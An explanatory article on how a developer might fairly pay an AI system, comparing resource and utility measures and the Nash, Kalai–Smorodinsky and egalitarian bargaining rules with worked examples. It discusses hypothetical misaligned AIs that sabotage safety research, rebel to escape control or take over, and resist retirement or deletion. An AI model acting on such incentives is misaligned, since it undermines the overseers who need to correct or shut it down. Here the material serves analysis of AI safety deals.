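# Measuring an AI's fair share: resources received or preferences satisfied

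## An AI whose goals cost little to satisfy

Fair division, a topic in economics and moral philosophy, is the study of how several parties should share something that each has a claim to. The parties are usually people, such as heirs, business partners or a divorcing couple, but writers on AI safety have added a case in which one of them is an AI system. The AI does some work, its developer pays it, and somebody has to decide how much. This is difficult because a tiny payment might satisfy some AIs' goals almost completely, so the developer could keep nearly all the money while the AI got nearly everything it wanted.

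The idea of paying AIs comes from a worry about misalignment. A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers did not intend, and a capable one might try to escape their control to achieve them. Thornley and MacAskill (2026), in *Risk-Averse AIs*, a report from the research organisation Forethought, point out that such an AI has little to lose by trying. If it pursues its goals openly, humans will modify it or shut it down, so even a rebellion that will probably fail may be its best option. A wage gives the AI more to lose, because it forfeits all future payments if it rebels and fails.

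Payment could also buy help. The central deal in Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, the work of an AI safety group, is with an AI that is misaligned but too weak to have much chance of taking over. The AI would show its developers how it is misaligned, stop sabotaging their safety research, and tell them about any security holes it knows of. In return the developers would donate money to a foundation, earmarked for that AI's interests, and the AI and the foundation's trustees would decide how to spend it. (Most of the money would probably sit in escrow until humans could check whether the AI had kept its side of the bargain.)

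An AI doesn't have to be conscious to make deals. In Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, a 2026 piece of journalism, Redwood researcher Alexa Pan says that AIs only need to act as though they can make deals. Fairness seems to require more, since nobody can be unfair to a vending machine, however reliably it responds to coins. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, think that some digital minds might be sentient or have some other basis for claiming moral or political status. The discussion below assumes that fairness applies to the AI.

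### Surplus, utility and two ways to measure a share

Two parties make a deal because it leaves them with more than they would have without it. Their joint gain is the *surplus*. The *disagreement point* is what each party gets if they make no deal. For an AI, that could be nothing, or whatever it expects to get from a rebellion.

A *utility function* assigns numbers to outcomes to represent one party's preferences, including its choices between gambles. The party prefers whichever option has the higher average utility, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Suppose that an AI's utility rises more between $10 and $11 than between $1,000 and $1,001. As Thornley and MacAskill explain, this means only that the AI prefers a coin toss between $11 and $1,000 to a coin toss between $10 and $1,001. It doesn't imply that the AI enjoys the eleventh dollar more than the 1,001st, or would work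 harder for it.

An AI's utility numbers also have no unit in common with anyone else's. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, note that one can multiply a utility function by a positive constant, or add a constant to it, without changing any choice the party makes. Saying that an AI gained more utility from a deal than its developer did is therefore an *interpersonal comparison*, which requires a further assumption that puts the two parties on a common scale.

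There are two ways to judge a division. The *resource measure* is what each party receives, such as money or compute (processing power). The *utility measure* is how far the division satisfies each party's preferences. The choice between them matters a great deal when one party needs far less than the other to get what it wants, though it may not matter much for two people with similar needs and tastes.

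### Three kinds of cheap goal

A *satiable* preference is one that a limited amount of resources can fully satisfy, after which more resources have no value to the party. Shulman and Bostrom give extreme examples, such as a digital mind that wants there to be at least fourteen stars, or one that wants someone to press a particular red button at least once. Satisfying the preference about stars takes no resources, since the stars already exist. Shulman and Bostrom also note that some philosophers who identify well-being with the satisfaction of preferences exclude unreasonable ones, such as those of a person obsessed with counting the blades of grass on Princeton's lawns. On a view like that, pressing the button may not improve the AI's well-being, however badly the AI wants it, so anyone who uses the utility measure has to decide which preferences count.

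Satiable goals can still require vast resources. In *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon imagined an AI that values copies of a particular genome, up to some number n. If a trillionth of the universe is enough to make n copies, the AI would rather have that trillionth for certain than a 10% chance of the whole. If making n copies takes the entire universe, it prefers the gamble. Another AI might need a millionth of the universe's resources before its goals are mostly satisfied, and hardly care what happens to the rest. A millionth would be worth an enormous amount in dollars, but it is such a small share that the AI might well get it without any promise. If the AI had helped humans keep control, one person in a thousand might later be grateful enough to give it a thousandth of what they owned. If people owned roughly equal amounts,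 those gifts would add up to the millionth it needed.

With a *nearly satiable* preference more is always better, but by amounts that soon become minute. The example that Thornley and MacAskill use is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w),

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars. Utility starts at 0 and climbs towards 1 without ever reaching it, and each further $69 or so closes half of the remaining gap. An AI like this is *risk-averse in resources*: it prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average, because each further dollar adds less utility. Thornley and MacAskill want developers to train AIs towards roughly these preferences, and *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) reports one method of training for risk aversion. What the AI ultimately cares about can be almost anything. Even an AI that wants paperclips might be cheap to please, as Redwood Research observes, if the strength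 of its caring does not grow in proportion to the number of paperclips.

A *steep but unlimited* goal is cheap only in the sense that each dollar adds a lot of utility. Shulman and Bostrom describe digital minds that could buy faster hardware to experience thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. At low speeds, the gain would be nearly linear in the money spent, so they would always want another dollar. A small payment would not satisfy such an AI. If its utility rises linearly with resources and it sees a 50% chance of taking over the universe, only an offer of more than half the universe would keep it from trying. Multiplying its utility function by a million would change none of its choices, so the steepness shows up only when its utility is compared with someone else's.

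It is uncertain which of these goals real systems have or will have. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* treats some form of wanting to score well as the leading candidate. If an AI wants a grader to give its behaviour a high score, the developer can arrange that without changing the model it deploys. Some existing models have also shown what may be preferences against being retired, or for continuing to have a voice through a blog. An AI might also want its developer to store its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) permanently. Storage costs little, though weights are hard to divide into shares, since a developer either keeps them or does not.

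Redwood Research compares such drives to hunger, which is compatible with being a good person but would lead almost anyone to steal if they had no honest way to eat. The comparison works only for drives that take few resources to satisfy, and goals that take many can sound very similar. An AI that wants high scores because they would bring it long-term power would not be satisfied by a number in a log file. Neither would an AI that wants influence over the weights its developer relies on for its most important work.

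### The least an AI would accept

For a nearly satiable AI the lowest acceptable payment can be startlingly small. Thornley and MacAskill take the utility function above and suppose that the AI sees a 50% chance of rebelling successfully. Success would bring it a fortune so large that its utility is practically 1, and failure would leave it with nothing. If it cooperates, it thinks there is a 51% chance that humans will pay the x dollars they promised, and a 49% chance that they will pay nothing. Rebellion is then worth 0.5 to the AI. Cooperation is worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)), and this exceeds 0.5 once

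x > 100 × ln(0.51 / (0.51 − 0.5)) ≈ 393.18.

So $394 is enough to get the AI to cooperate. It gives up an even chance at the universe for a very slightly better than even chance of $394. For an AI that discounts future money at 10% a year, that sum is equivalent to a wage of about 10 cents a day. Most of the sum compensates the AI for its doubt that it will be paid, since an AI that was certain of payment would cooperate for $70.

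The result depends on how risk-averse the AI is. Thornley and MacAskill also consider an AI with a coefficient of 0.000001, compared with 0.01 for the first AI. This AI treats gambles of around $1,000 almost as a risk-neutral agent would, and with the same probabilities it would want about $3.9 million not to rebel. That may still be worth paying if the AI is very powerful. But a deal worth a few thousand dollars would come nowhere near satisfying its preferences, so whether a goal is cheap to satisfy depends partly on how much there is to share.

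This calculation doesn't show that $394 is a fair price. If the AI's chance of a successful rebellion were 1% and everything else stayed the same, the least it would accept would fall to about $2. The AI would be doing the same work for the same developer, and the price would have dropped only because its threat was weaker. Thornley and MacAskill recommend paying tens, hundreds or even thousands of times the minimum. Their reasons are mostly practical (humans might misjudge how risk-averse the AI is, or how much it trusts them), but one is that future AIs may be moral patients, beings whose interests matter for their own sake, in which case paying a larger salary may be more ethical.

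There is also an upper limit, the most that humans would give before they preferred no deal. Redwood Research treats the amount as a bargaining problem between these limits, and says that humans need not go anywhere near their upper limit when an AI has diminishing returns to resources. This is useful for humans to know, but it leaves open whether they ought to take advantage of it.

*Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* comes closer to the question, because it distinguishes what humans would be willing to pay an AI from what they ought to pay it. An AI's admission that it is misaligned might be worth tens of thousands of dollars or more to humans, but what they ethically owe the AI could be different, perhaps an "easy retirement" in which it runs slowly in a secure environment. One suggestion for compensation in the further future is to pay AIs in proportion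 to how much they reduced the risk of catastrophe. This would determine how much one helpful AI should get relative to another, but not the absolute amount. The essay's preferred proposal is to pay enough to make cooperation comfortably worthwhile for the AI, perhaps with an added promise that the compensation will be fair, but it gives no figure for fair compensation and no rule for finding one.

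### A running example

A simpler case, without rebellion, is enough to compare the rules. An AI can do a piece of work worth $10,000 to its developer. If they make no deal, the AI does not do the work and both get nothing, so the surplus is $10,000 and the disagreement point is zero for each. The developer's utility is linear in money. The AI has no other wealth and does not mind the work, and its utility is again 1 − e^(−0.01w), where w is now the payment it receives. This is the nearly satiable AI. A variant, the satiable AI, has a utility that rises linearly from 0 with no payment to 1 at $100 and stays at 1 for any larger payment.

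| Payment to the AI | Developer keeps | Utility of the nearly satiable AI | Utility of the satiable AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $9,999 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| $100 | $9,900 | 0.632 | 1 |
| $394 | $9,606 | 0.981 | 1 |
| $1,000 | $9,000 | 0.99995 | 1 |
| $5,000 | $5,000 | 1 minus about 2 × 10⁻²² | 1 |

With nothing to fall back on, either AI would accept a single cent, so $394 is no longer the minimum payment, but it is still a convenient example. A utility of 0.981 means that the nearly satiable AI would rather keep its $394 than take a 98% chance of unlimited wealth and a 2% chance of nothing. The developer keeps about 96% of the most it could have had. The AI therefore comes slightly closer to its own best outcome than the developer does, though treating the two percentages as comparable is a contested assumption. In money, the developer receives 24 times as much as the AI.

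An equal split gives each side $5,000. The satiable AI has no use for $4,900 of its half. The nearly satiable AI prefers $5,000 to $1,000, but so slightly that it would take a certain $1,000 over a gamble that pays $5,000 with a 1 in 20,000 chance of paying nothing. The developer gives up $4,000, every dollar of which it values in full, to satisfy that slight preference.

If fairness concerns satisfied preferences, $394 may be a fair reward for $10,000 worth of work, because the AI wants little more and a larger payment looks close to waste. If fairness concerns resources, being easy to please has cost the AI more than $4,600, which the developer has kept.

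## The Nash solution and what scale invariance means

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) asked how much each of two parties should expect to get when they can gain by working together in more than one way. His answer uses only each party's own preferences and never compares one party's satisfaction with the other's. It therefore seems well suited to an AI, whose utility numbers share no unit with its developer's. In the running example, Nash's rule gives the AI about $457 of the $10,000.

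### The problem and the four axioms

Nash plots every possible agreement as a point on a graph, with one party's utility on each axis. He includes gambles, such as a coin toss that decides which of two divisions the parties carry out. This makes the set of points convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The zero of a utility function is arbitrary, so he sets each party's utility to 0 at the disagreement point. A *solution* is a rule that picks one point from every such set.

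He then looks for conditions that a reasonable rule would meet. Modern presentations, such as Roth and Malouf (1982), in *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining*, list four:

- *Pareto optimality.* The rule never picks an agreement if another one would make one party better off and the other no worse off.
- *Symmetry.* If the set looks the same when the parties swap places, both get the same utility.
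- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* If the rule picks a certain agreement, it still picks that agreement after some of the others become unavailable.
- *Scale invariance.* If one party's utility numbers are multiplied by a positive constant or shifted by a constant, the rule still picks the same agreement.

Nash's paper states only the first three as numbered conditions. Scale invariance comes earlier, with the theory of utility. The zero and unit of a party's utility numbers are arbitrary, so a rule whose choice depended on them would be responding to something that isn't a fact about the party.

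Nash interprets symmetry as equal bargaining skill. He defends the independence condition by arguing that if two people would settle on a bargain when every option is open, they should be willing to promise beforehand not to consider some of the other bargains. For example, if company policy capped payments to AIs at $1,000, the AI would still get $457. Critics reject this condition more often than the others, and Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced it to create a rival rule.

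Only one rule meets all four conditions. It picks the agreement that maximises

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂),

where u₁ and u₂ are the two parties' utilities from the agreement and d₁ and d₂ are their utilities without one. Nash illustrates this with Bill and Jack, who have some small possessions to barter and no money. Under his rule Bill hands over a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and gets a pen, a toy and a knife. On the utility numbers that Nash made up for them, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. It would be wrong to conclude that Bill did better. Someone could multiply all of Jack's numbers by ten, so that he gained 50, and the same objects would change hands.

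### Why it has to be the product

The proof starts with the agreement that has the largest product of gains. Exactly one pair of utilities achieves this, because the set is convex and bounded and includes its boundary. We then rescale each party's utility so that its gain at this agreement is 1, which puts the agreement at the point (1, 1). In the running example, that means dividing the developer's dollars by 9,543 and the AI's utility by 0.990.

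After this rescaling, no available point has utilities that add up to more than 2. Suppose one did, and call it (1 + a, 1 + b), with a + b greater than 0. The parties could then agree to a gamble that gives that point with a small probability ε and (1, 1) otherwise. The product of their expected gains would be (1 + εa)(1 + εb) = 1 + ε(a + b) + ε²ab. For a small enough ε this is more than 1, which contradicts 1 being the maximum product.

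So every available point lies on or below the line u₁ + u₂ = 2. This means a large enough square, symmetrical between the parties and with one side along that line, contains all the available points. If the parties could choose any point in the square, Pareto optimality would put the solution on the line, and symmetry would put it at (1, 1). Since (1, 1) is one of the available points, the independence condition makes it the solution when the parties can choose only from those points. Scale invariance then lets us convert the solution back to the original units.

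The argument rules out outcomes such as the equal split. In the rescaled units, $5,000 each gives the developer 0.52 and the AI 1.01, a total of only 1.53. Compared with the split that gives the AI $457, the AI gains about 1% and the developer loses nearly half.

### Size and shape

Multiplying the AI's utility function by a million makes every product a million times larger, so the same agreement still has the largest product. Maximizing the sum of the utilities could select a different agreement after the change. If the AI's utility is k times its payment w, the sum is largest when the AI gets all the money if k is more than 1, and none if k is less than 1. The product is kw(10,000 − w), which is largest at w = $5,000 for every k.

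An AI whose utility rises steeply and without limit with money therefore gets half. The digital minds that could spend each dollar on a lot of subjective time would get $5,000, and so would an AI that barely cared about money, as long as each dollar mattered as much to it as the one before. Nash reached the same result for two people, who make equal profits when utility is linear in money for both.

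Nash's rule can take account of how little it costs to satisfy an AI, so it doesn't always divide the money equally. Scale invariance means only that the size of the utility numbers doesn't affect the division. Multiplying all of an AI's utilities by the same positive number leaves the shape of its utility curve unchanged, and the division still depends on that shape, meaning how much the thousandth dollar adds compared with the tenth.

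For the running AI, the product to maximise is (10,000 − w)(1 − e^(−0.01w)). Writing w = 100z and setting the derivative to zero gives

e^z + z = 101,

so z is about 4.569 and the payment is about $457. The AI gets 4.6% of the money and 99% of its maximum utility. At this point another dollar would increase the AI's gain by about a hundredth of a percent, and would reduce the developer's gain by the same percentage. Nash's rule always balances proportional changes like these (when the parties can make small adjustments), which is how it can do without a common unit.

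The satiable AI gets $100. Its utility is linear up to that amount, so the Nash product keeps rising as it would for any linear bargainer. Beyond that amount, a larger payment costs the developer money without raising the AI's utility. If the AI's needs had cost $3,000, it would have received $3,000, and if they had cost $8,000, it would have received $5,000. Such an AI gets everything it wants if that costs no more than half the surplus.

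Making the work more valuable barely helps the nearly satiable AI. If the work is worth $1,000,000, the equation becomes e^z + z = 10,001 and the payment rises to about $921, or 0.09% of the total. The payment roughly doubles when the surplus grows a hundredfold. Each further tenfold increase in the surplus would add about $230 to the payment.

The Nash solution depends on how curved the utility function is over the range of money at stake. The table keeps the $10,000 surplus and the utility form 1 − e^(−αw), and changes only α, the coefficient of risk aversion.

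| Coefficient α | Nash payment to the AI | AI's share of the money |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $69 | 0.7% |
| 0.01 (the running AI) | $457 | 4.6% |
| 0.001 | $2,177 | 21.8% |
| 0.0001 | $4,429 | 44.3% |
| 0.000001 | $4,994 | 49.9% |

The AI in the last row is the one that would want millions of dollars not to rebel. Its utility is almost linear over a range of $10,000, so it gets almost half.

### Why caution costs a bargainer money

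The table is an instance of a general theorem that Richard Kihlstrom, Alvin Roth and David Schmeidler proved in 1981. As Rausser and Simon (2016) restate it in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, a party does better under the Nash solution when its opponent is replaced by someone who is more risk-averse about every gamble.

This follows from the condition for a maximum, which is that both parties have the same proportional gain in utility from one more dollar. A party's proportional gain is u′/u, the slope of its utility function divided by its height above the disagreement point. A more risk-averse party has a utility function of the form φ(u), where φ is increasing and bends downwards, with φ(0) = 0. For any such φ, the slope φ′(u) is smaller than the average φ(u)/u, so the party's proportional gain from another dollar is smaller at every payment. The two parties' proportional gains are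 therefore equal at a lower payment to the more risk-averse party.

Giving the AI more bargaining power doesn't remove this effect. De Koster, Peters and colleagues, in *Risk Sensitivity, Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives and Continuity of Bargaining Solutions*, prove that it holds for every rule that satisfies Pareto optimality, scale invariance and the independence condition and leaves neither party worse off than with no deal. Their proof doesn't require symmetry, which one can drop by raising each party's gain to an exponent that represents its bargaining strength before multiplying. For the running AI to get an equal split this way, its exponent would have to be about 10²⁰ times the developer's.

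Rausser and Simon also show that the theorem is fragile. It requires the cautious party to be more risk-averse about all gambles, including those that might end in no deal or a very bad one, and these are the gambles that matter. For any bargainer, they can construct another who is more cautious about every gamble except those that risk one of the worst outcomes, yet bargains harder against everyone. So an AI that turned down risky bets between $1,000 and $10,000 would not necessarily accept a low wage. Whether it did would depend on how readily it would risk losing the deal when the offer was small.

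A different exception arises when the deal itself might leave a party worse off than no deal. *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes* (Roth and Rothblum, 1982) shows that greater risk aversion can then be an advantage, because a cautious party needs better terms to make up for the risk.

Under the Nash solution, a more risk-averse AI could easily be promised a larger payment for confessing to misalignment if confessing might also lose it money. Suppose an AI has some savings, and confessing gives it a 90% chance of receiving the agreed payment and a 10% chance of receiving nothing and losing $230. The confession is worth $10,000 to the developer either way. An AI with a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.009 would be promised about $669, and a slightly more risk-averse AI with a coefficient of 0.01 would be promised about $1,048. If the payment were certain,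 the first AI would get $496 and the second $457. If the possible loss were $231, no payment could persuade the second AI to confess, because its utility has an upper limit and even unlimited wealth would not make up for the risk.

### What the curve records

The AI's pay under the Nash solution is low because of the curvature of its utility function. As *Risk-Averse AIs* points out, utility numbers of this kind represent only the AI's choices between gambles, so the curvature doesn't necessarily reflect how satisfied the AI is. If $457 gives the AI 99% of its maximum utility, that means it is indifferent between $457 and a 99% chance of unlimited wealth. It could have that preference because the first few hundred dollars get it most of what it wants, or because it hates taking chances, even though it cares about its thousandth dollar as much as its first.

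This possibility is plausible, because Thornley and MacAskill suggest training AIs to be risk-averse and to work just as hard for a dollar when they have $1,000 as when they have $10. Under the Nash solution, the extra dollar at $1,000 would still count for almost nothing.

It is also strange that attitudes to risk affect the division at all, since the AI receives its $457 for certain. Volij and Winter (2002), in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, raise this puzzle and examine bargaining under another theory of choice, which separates a party's attitude to risk from its attitude to wealth. In that theory, each extra dollar is always worth the same to a party, and a cautious party instead gives extra weight to the probabilities of bad results. When both parties dislike risk, the Nash division is equal, however strongly each dislikes it. An AI could be extremely wary of gambles in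 this sense and still receive $5,000. How much an AI loses by being cautious therefore depends on which theory of choice best describes it, and it is unclear which theory that will be.

One reply is that gambles are the best evidence available. If an AI refuses to risk $457 for a 98% chance of a fortune, the refusal is some evidence of how much the fortune matters to it, and it is hard to name any other behaviour that measures strength of preference without relying on the AI's own reports. De Clippel (2009) also stresses that the Nash solution depends only on preferences, provided that these include preferences between lotteries, so using it doesn't require believing that utility is a quantity of anything. This is a good defence against the charge that the solution rests on fictitious numbers, but it doesn't justify using those numbers to show that the AI is 99% satisfied.

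Volij and Winter find a further problem with scale invariance, which is that it requires more than the argument for it supports. Imagine two people dividing 50 poker chips, each worth one cent to whoever holds it, and suppose that utility is linear in money for both. Then the chips become worth two cents each to one of them. Nobody has changed the units in which anyone measures utility. A real fact about the world is different. On the graph, however, the effect is exactly the same as a change of units, so a scale-invariant rule must divide the chips as before. (In laboratory experiments people often divide them differently.)

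For the steep but unlimited AI, the factor k could be an arbitrary choice by whoever wrote down the utility function, or it could reflect the fact that a dollar buys this AI a thousand years of experience. The argument that preferences have no natural unit justifies ignoring k if it is arbitrary. If k reflects a difference in experience, the argument justifies ignoring it only if a thousand years of an AI's experience can't be compared with a dollar's worth of benefit to its developer, which is a much more contentious claim.

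### The solution as a forecast

Nash's paper refers both to "fair bargains" and to what rational parties should expect, without clearly separating the two. Many economists treat the solution purely as a prediction. In 1930, twenty years before Nash, the Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen described a bargaining process that leads to the same division. Harsanyi (1956) examined the two theories together in *Approaches to the Bargaining Problem Before and After the Theory of Games*.

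In Zeuthen's process, each party makes a proposal and then works out the largest risk of breakdown it would run to hold out for its own proposal rather than accept the other's. The party willing to run the smaller risk concedes next. Suppose the AI demands $5,000 and the developer offers $394. By accepting, the AI would lose 1.9% of the utility it is demanding, so it would hold out only if the risk of breakdown were below 1.9%. The developer would drop from $9,606 to $5,000 by accepting, so it would run a risk of up to 48%, and the AI concedes. But if the AI demands $1,000 and the developer offers $100, the AI would run a risk of up to 37% and the developer only 9%, so the developer concedes. A little algebra shows that the party that concedes is always the one whose proposal has the smaller product of gains, so the concessions lead towards the Nash solution.

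Zeuthen did not explain why rational parties would follow this procedure. Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model gave a stricter account, in which two impatient parties take turns making offers, with no limit on the number of rounds. MIT's *6.972* (2005), a set of game theory lecture notes, gives the result for a divisible sum of money. If δ₁ and δ₂ are the factors by which the parties discount each round of delay, the first to propose gets a share of (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂), and the other accepts at once. With equal discount factors, the first proposer's share is 1/(1 + δ), which approaches one half as the delay between offers shrinks.

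Rubinstein, Ken Binmore and Asher Wolinsky later analysed a version in which the parties worry about breakdown instead of delay. If each refusal in the running example brings a 1% chance that the deal collapses, the AI would ask for $509 if it went first, and the developer would offer $413 if the developer went first. With a 0.1% chance of collapse, the figures are $462 and $452. The two offers in each pair give the same product of gains and lie on either side of the amount that maximises it, so they approach that amount, $457, as the chance of collapse falls towards zero.

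Risk attitude affects the outcome because the possibility of a breakdown determines what each party can hold out for, even though no breakdown happens. A party that fears a breakdown more has to settle for less. Volij and Winter have some doubts about explanations of this kind, since the probabilities are not part of Nash's own model. The prediction is also sensitive to details. In a bargaining model Martin Osborne studied, where the parties are uncertain about each other, greater risk aversion in one can make the other worse off, and a party may want to appear more cautious than it is.

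The $457 figure is doubtful as a forecast about AIs and their developers for simpler reasons. Nash assumed that both parties are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences. A developer controls what its AI sees, can run the same negotiation a thousand times to find out what the AI will accept, and can ignore counteroffers. If the developer can make a single final offer and the AI believes it is final, the AI will accept a cent. The forecast would be more plausible for an AI with some real ability to withhold its work.

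### The solution as a standard of fairness

Even a perfect forecast wouldn't show that the outcome was fair. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, in *Games and Decisions* (1957), discussed a rich man and a poor man who have to agree on how to share some money. Suppose the sum is $100, the rich man's utility is linear, and the poor man's is the square root of what he receives. The Nash solution gives the poor man $33 and the rich man $67. The poor man gets less because he needs the money more and is therefore less willing to risk losing the deal.

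The AI in the running example has a curve of the same general kind, but perhaps for a different reason. The poor man's curve bends because he urgently needs his first dollars, while the AI's might bend because it has no use for later ones. Scale invariance makes these two cases equivalent, since it keeps only the ratio between the value of early and late dollars. People who find the poor man's $33 unjust are assuming that a dollar does more for him than for the rich man, which Nash's framework can't express. Someone who thinks $457 is enough for the AI may be making a similar comparison, that the developer would get more out of the remaining thousands.

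Amartya Sen objected in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) that a solution of this kind may predict well and still be a poor guide to what is desirable. Workers who would starve without a job may agree to terrible wages, and their agreement doesn't make the wages good. The problem here comes more from the disagreement point than from the curve. John Rawls held that a fair agreement has to remove the bargaining advantages that history and accident have given people. *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka 2025) quotes a passage in which Rawls denies that a division "according to their threat advantage" can be the basis of political justice.

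The AI's payment depends heavily on such advantages. Suppose that an older system could do $9,900 worth of the same job for free. The developer would then have $9,900 without a deal, leaving a surplus of only $100. The AI's payment would fall from $457 to $44, although its work and preferences are unchanged. Suppose instead that the developer will delete the AI if it refuses, and that the AI would be indifferent between carrying on with nothing and a coin toss between deletion and unlimited wealth. Its utility from deletion is then −1, and its payment falls from $457 to about $388, so the threat saves the developer $69 without being carried out.

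Nash can answer the second case, because his 1950 paper covers only situations in which neither party can affect the other's well-being without its consent, and deletion breaks that condition. It is harder to say what the disagreement point should be instead. If it is what the parties could really do to each other, the theory leaves little room for redistribution and fails even a minimal standard of impartiality, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Economics and Economic Justice*. If it is some morally acceptable starting point, most of what is fair must be decided before anyone multiplies utilities. An AI exists only because its developer made it, so it isn't obvious what it would have had otherwise.

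Rawls's remark is about the principles that govern a whole society, so one can accept it without thinking that every contract must cancel every advantage. People with rare skills earn more, and few would call all of those wages unjust. But whether AIs may own money, refuse work or avoid deletion is a question about a society's rules, and those rules set the disagreement point in every deal an AI makes.

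Nash's rule is easiest to defend as a standard of fairness when it is used for arbitration, which is how Luce and Raiffa discussed it. Two parties who can't reach an agreement ask a third to decide for them. The arbitrator has no mandate to correct the distribution of wealth or power they arrived with, and if her decision is too far from what they could get by bargaining, one of them will walk out. She may also have no defensible way to compare their satisfactions. This problem is more than technical when one party is an AI, since nobody knows whether it has any satisfactions to compare. Under these limits, there is a good case for a rule that treats the parties symmetrically, wastes nothing and doesn't depend on arbitrary units.

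Binmore draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same fact. He uses the Nash solution to predict what self-interested bargainers will agree to, and thinks a rule that needs no interpersonal comparison is therefore unsuited to judging fairness. An arbitrator who wants to give the poor man more because he needs it more, or the AI less because it needs so little, is already comparing the two sides and must specify a scale for the comparison.

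## Rules that compare how satisfied each party is

The Nash solution gives the running AI 99% of its maximum utility and the developer 95% of its maximum. Someone comparing those percentages might think the AI should give a little back until they are equal. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a rule that equalizes them. The egalitarian and utilitarian rules, unlike the other two, need an exchange rate between the AI's satisfaction and the developer's. Depending on the rate, the AI's payment can be as low as $10 or as high as $9,000.

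### Equal fractions of the best possible gain

The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule starts from each party's *best possible gain*, the most it could get from any agreement that leaves the other party no worse off than with no deal. It then picks the best agreement that gives both parties the same fraction of that gain. If a₁ and a₂ are the parties' utilities at their own best outcomes, this means

(u₁ − d₁) / (a₁ − d₁) = (u₂ − d₂) / (a₂ − d₂).

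The developer's best outcome is to keep all $10,000. The AI's is to receive all of it, which would bring its utility to practically 1. So the payment w solves

1 − e^(−0.01w) = 1 − w/10,000,

which gives about $339. Both parties reach 96.6% of their maximum. The satiable AI gets about $99 of the $100 it wants, and it and the developer both reach 99%.

The running AI gets $118 less than under Nash's rule because Nash's rule had left it ahead. A party that was behind gains from the change. When the poor man shared $100 with a rich man, Nash's rule gave him $33, or 58% of his maximum utility, while the rich man got 67% of his. Giving both men the same fraction of their maximum utility raises the poor man's share to $38. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, works through the same pair of utility curves for the European Union and a candidate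 country negotiating a tariff, and notes that a party still gets less under this rule if it is more risk-averse. The poor man's risk aversion costs him $12 under this rule, compared with $17 under Nash's.

In place of Nash's independence condition, Kalai and Smorodinsky require *individual monotonicity*: a party should not end up worse off when new agreements become possible and the other party's best possible gain stays the same. Nash's rule can violate this condition. Suppose an AI wants to run a simulation that takes $8,000 of computing, and values each part in proportion to its size. Under Nash's rule, it receives $5,000, enough for 62.5% of the simulation. Then someone finds a shortcut, so that the first $2,000 buys 60% of the simulation and the rest costs another $6,000. Any payment below $8,000 now buys more of the simulation, yet under Nash's rule the AI receives only $2,000, enough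 for 60%. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, the payment falls from $4,444 to $3,200, but the AI's satisfaction rises from 56% to 68%.

Only one rule combines this condition with Pareto optimality, symmetry and scale invariance. We can rescale both utilities so that each party's best possible gain is 1, and call the equal-fraction agreement x. If the parties could choose only x, no deal, either party's best outcome, or gambles among these, the problem would be symmetrical and its solution would be x. Bringing back the remaining options doesn't change either party's best possible gain, so neither party may end up worse off than at x. Since x is Pareto optimal, neither can end up better off without hurting the other, so the solution is still x.

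The drawback is that the division now depends on options nobody takes. Suppose the AI was going to get $339, and company policy then caps payments to AIs at $400. The cap lowers the AI's best possible gain by about 2%, and the AI's payment falls to $303.

David Gauthier made almost the same rule the centre of a theory of morality in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). In his account, each party opens by claiming its best possible outcome and then makes concessions. A party's *relative concession* is the part of its best possible gain that it gives up:

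(a − u) / (a − d).

Gauthier's rule picks the agreement that minimizes the largest relative concession. With two parties this usually means equal concessions, so it gives the Kalai–Smorodinsky result. At $339, the AI and the developer have each conceded 3.4% of what they claimed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) describes the same rule as maximizing the smallest proportionate gain.

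The 96.6% figure, like the AI's 99% under Nash's rule, reflects only choices between gambles, so treating equal percentages as equal satisfaction is a decision rather than a measurement. The percentage also depends on what else the party could have received. For an AI that values every dollar equally, $5,000 counts as 50% satisfaction when the surplus is $10,000 and 5% when the surplus is $100,000, although the $5,000 can buy the same things in both cases.

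### Equal gains

The *egalitarian* rule, which goes back to Kalai (1977), in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*, compares the gains themselves instead of fractions of them. It picks the best agreement at which

u₁ − d₁ = u₂ − d₂.

According to Samet and Kalai (1985), in *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games*, the rule reflects the idea that people who cooperate should get equal compensation for it, measured in utilities that someone has already made comparable. The rule also has an advantage over both Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, because no party ever loses when new agreements become possible. A developer that lifted its $400 cap would lose $36 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and nothing under this one.

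But comparing the two parties' gains is meaningful only if both are measured in the same units. Kıbrıs shows this with the tariff negotiation. When utility is linear for both sides, the egalitarian rule sets the tariff halfway. Doubling the European Union's utility numbers cuts its share of what is at stake from a half to a third, because the Union then appears to gain twice as much from every concession.

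The running example therefore needs an exchange rate. Let K be the developer gain, in dollars, that counts as much as taking the AI from nothing to full satisfaction. The payment then solves

K(1 − e^(−0.01w)) = 10,000 − w.

If K is $1,000, the AI gets about $9,000. The AI's gain can't count for more than $1,000, however much money it receives, so the developer has to give up money until its own gain also falls to $1,000. The first $1,000 brings the AI to 99.995% of full satisfaction, and the other $8,000 adds a gain that counts for about five cents.

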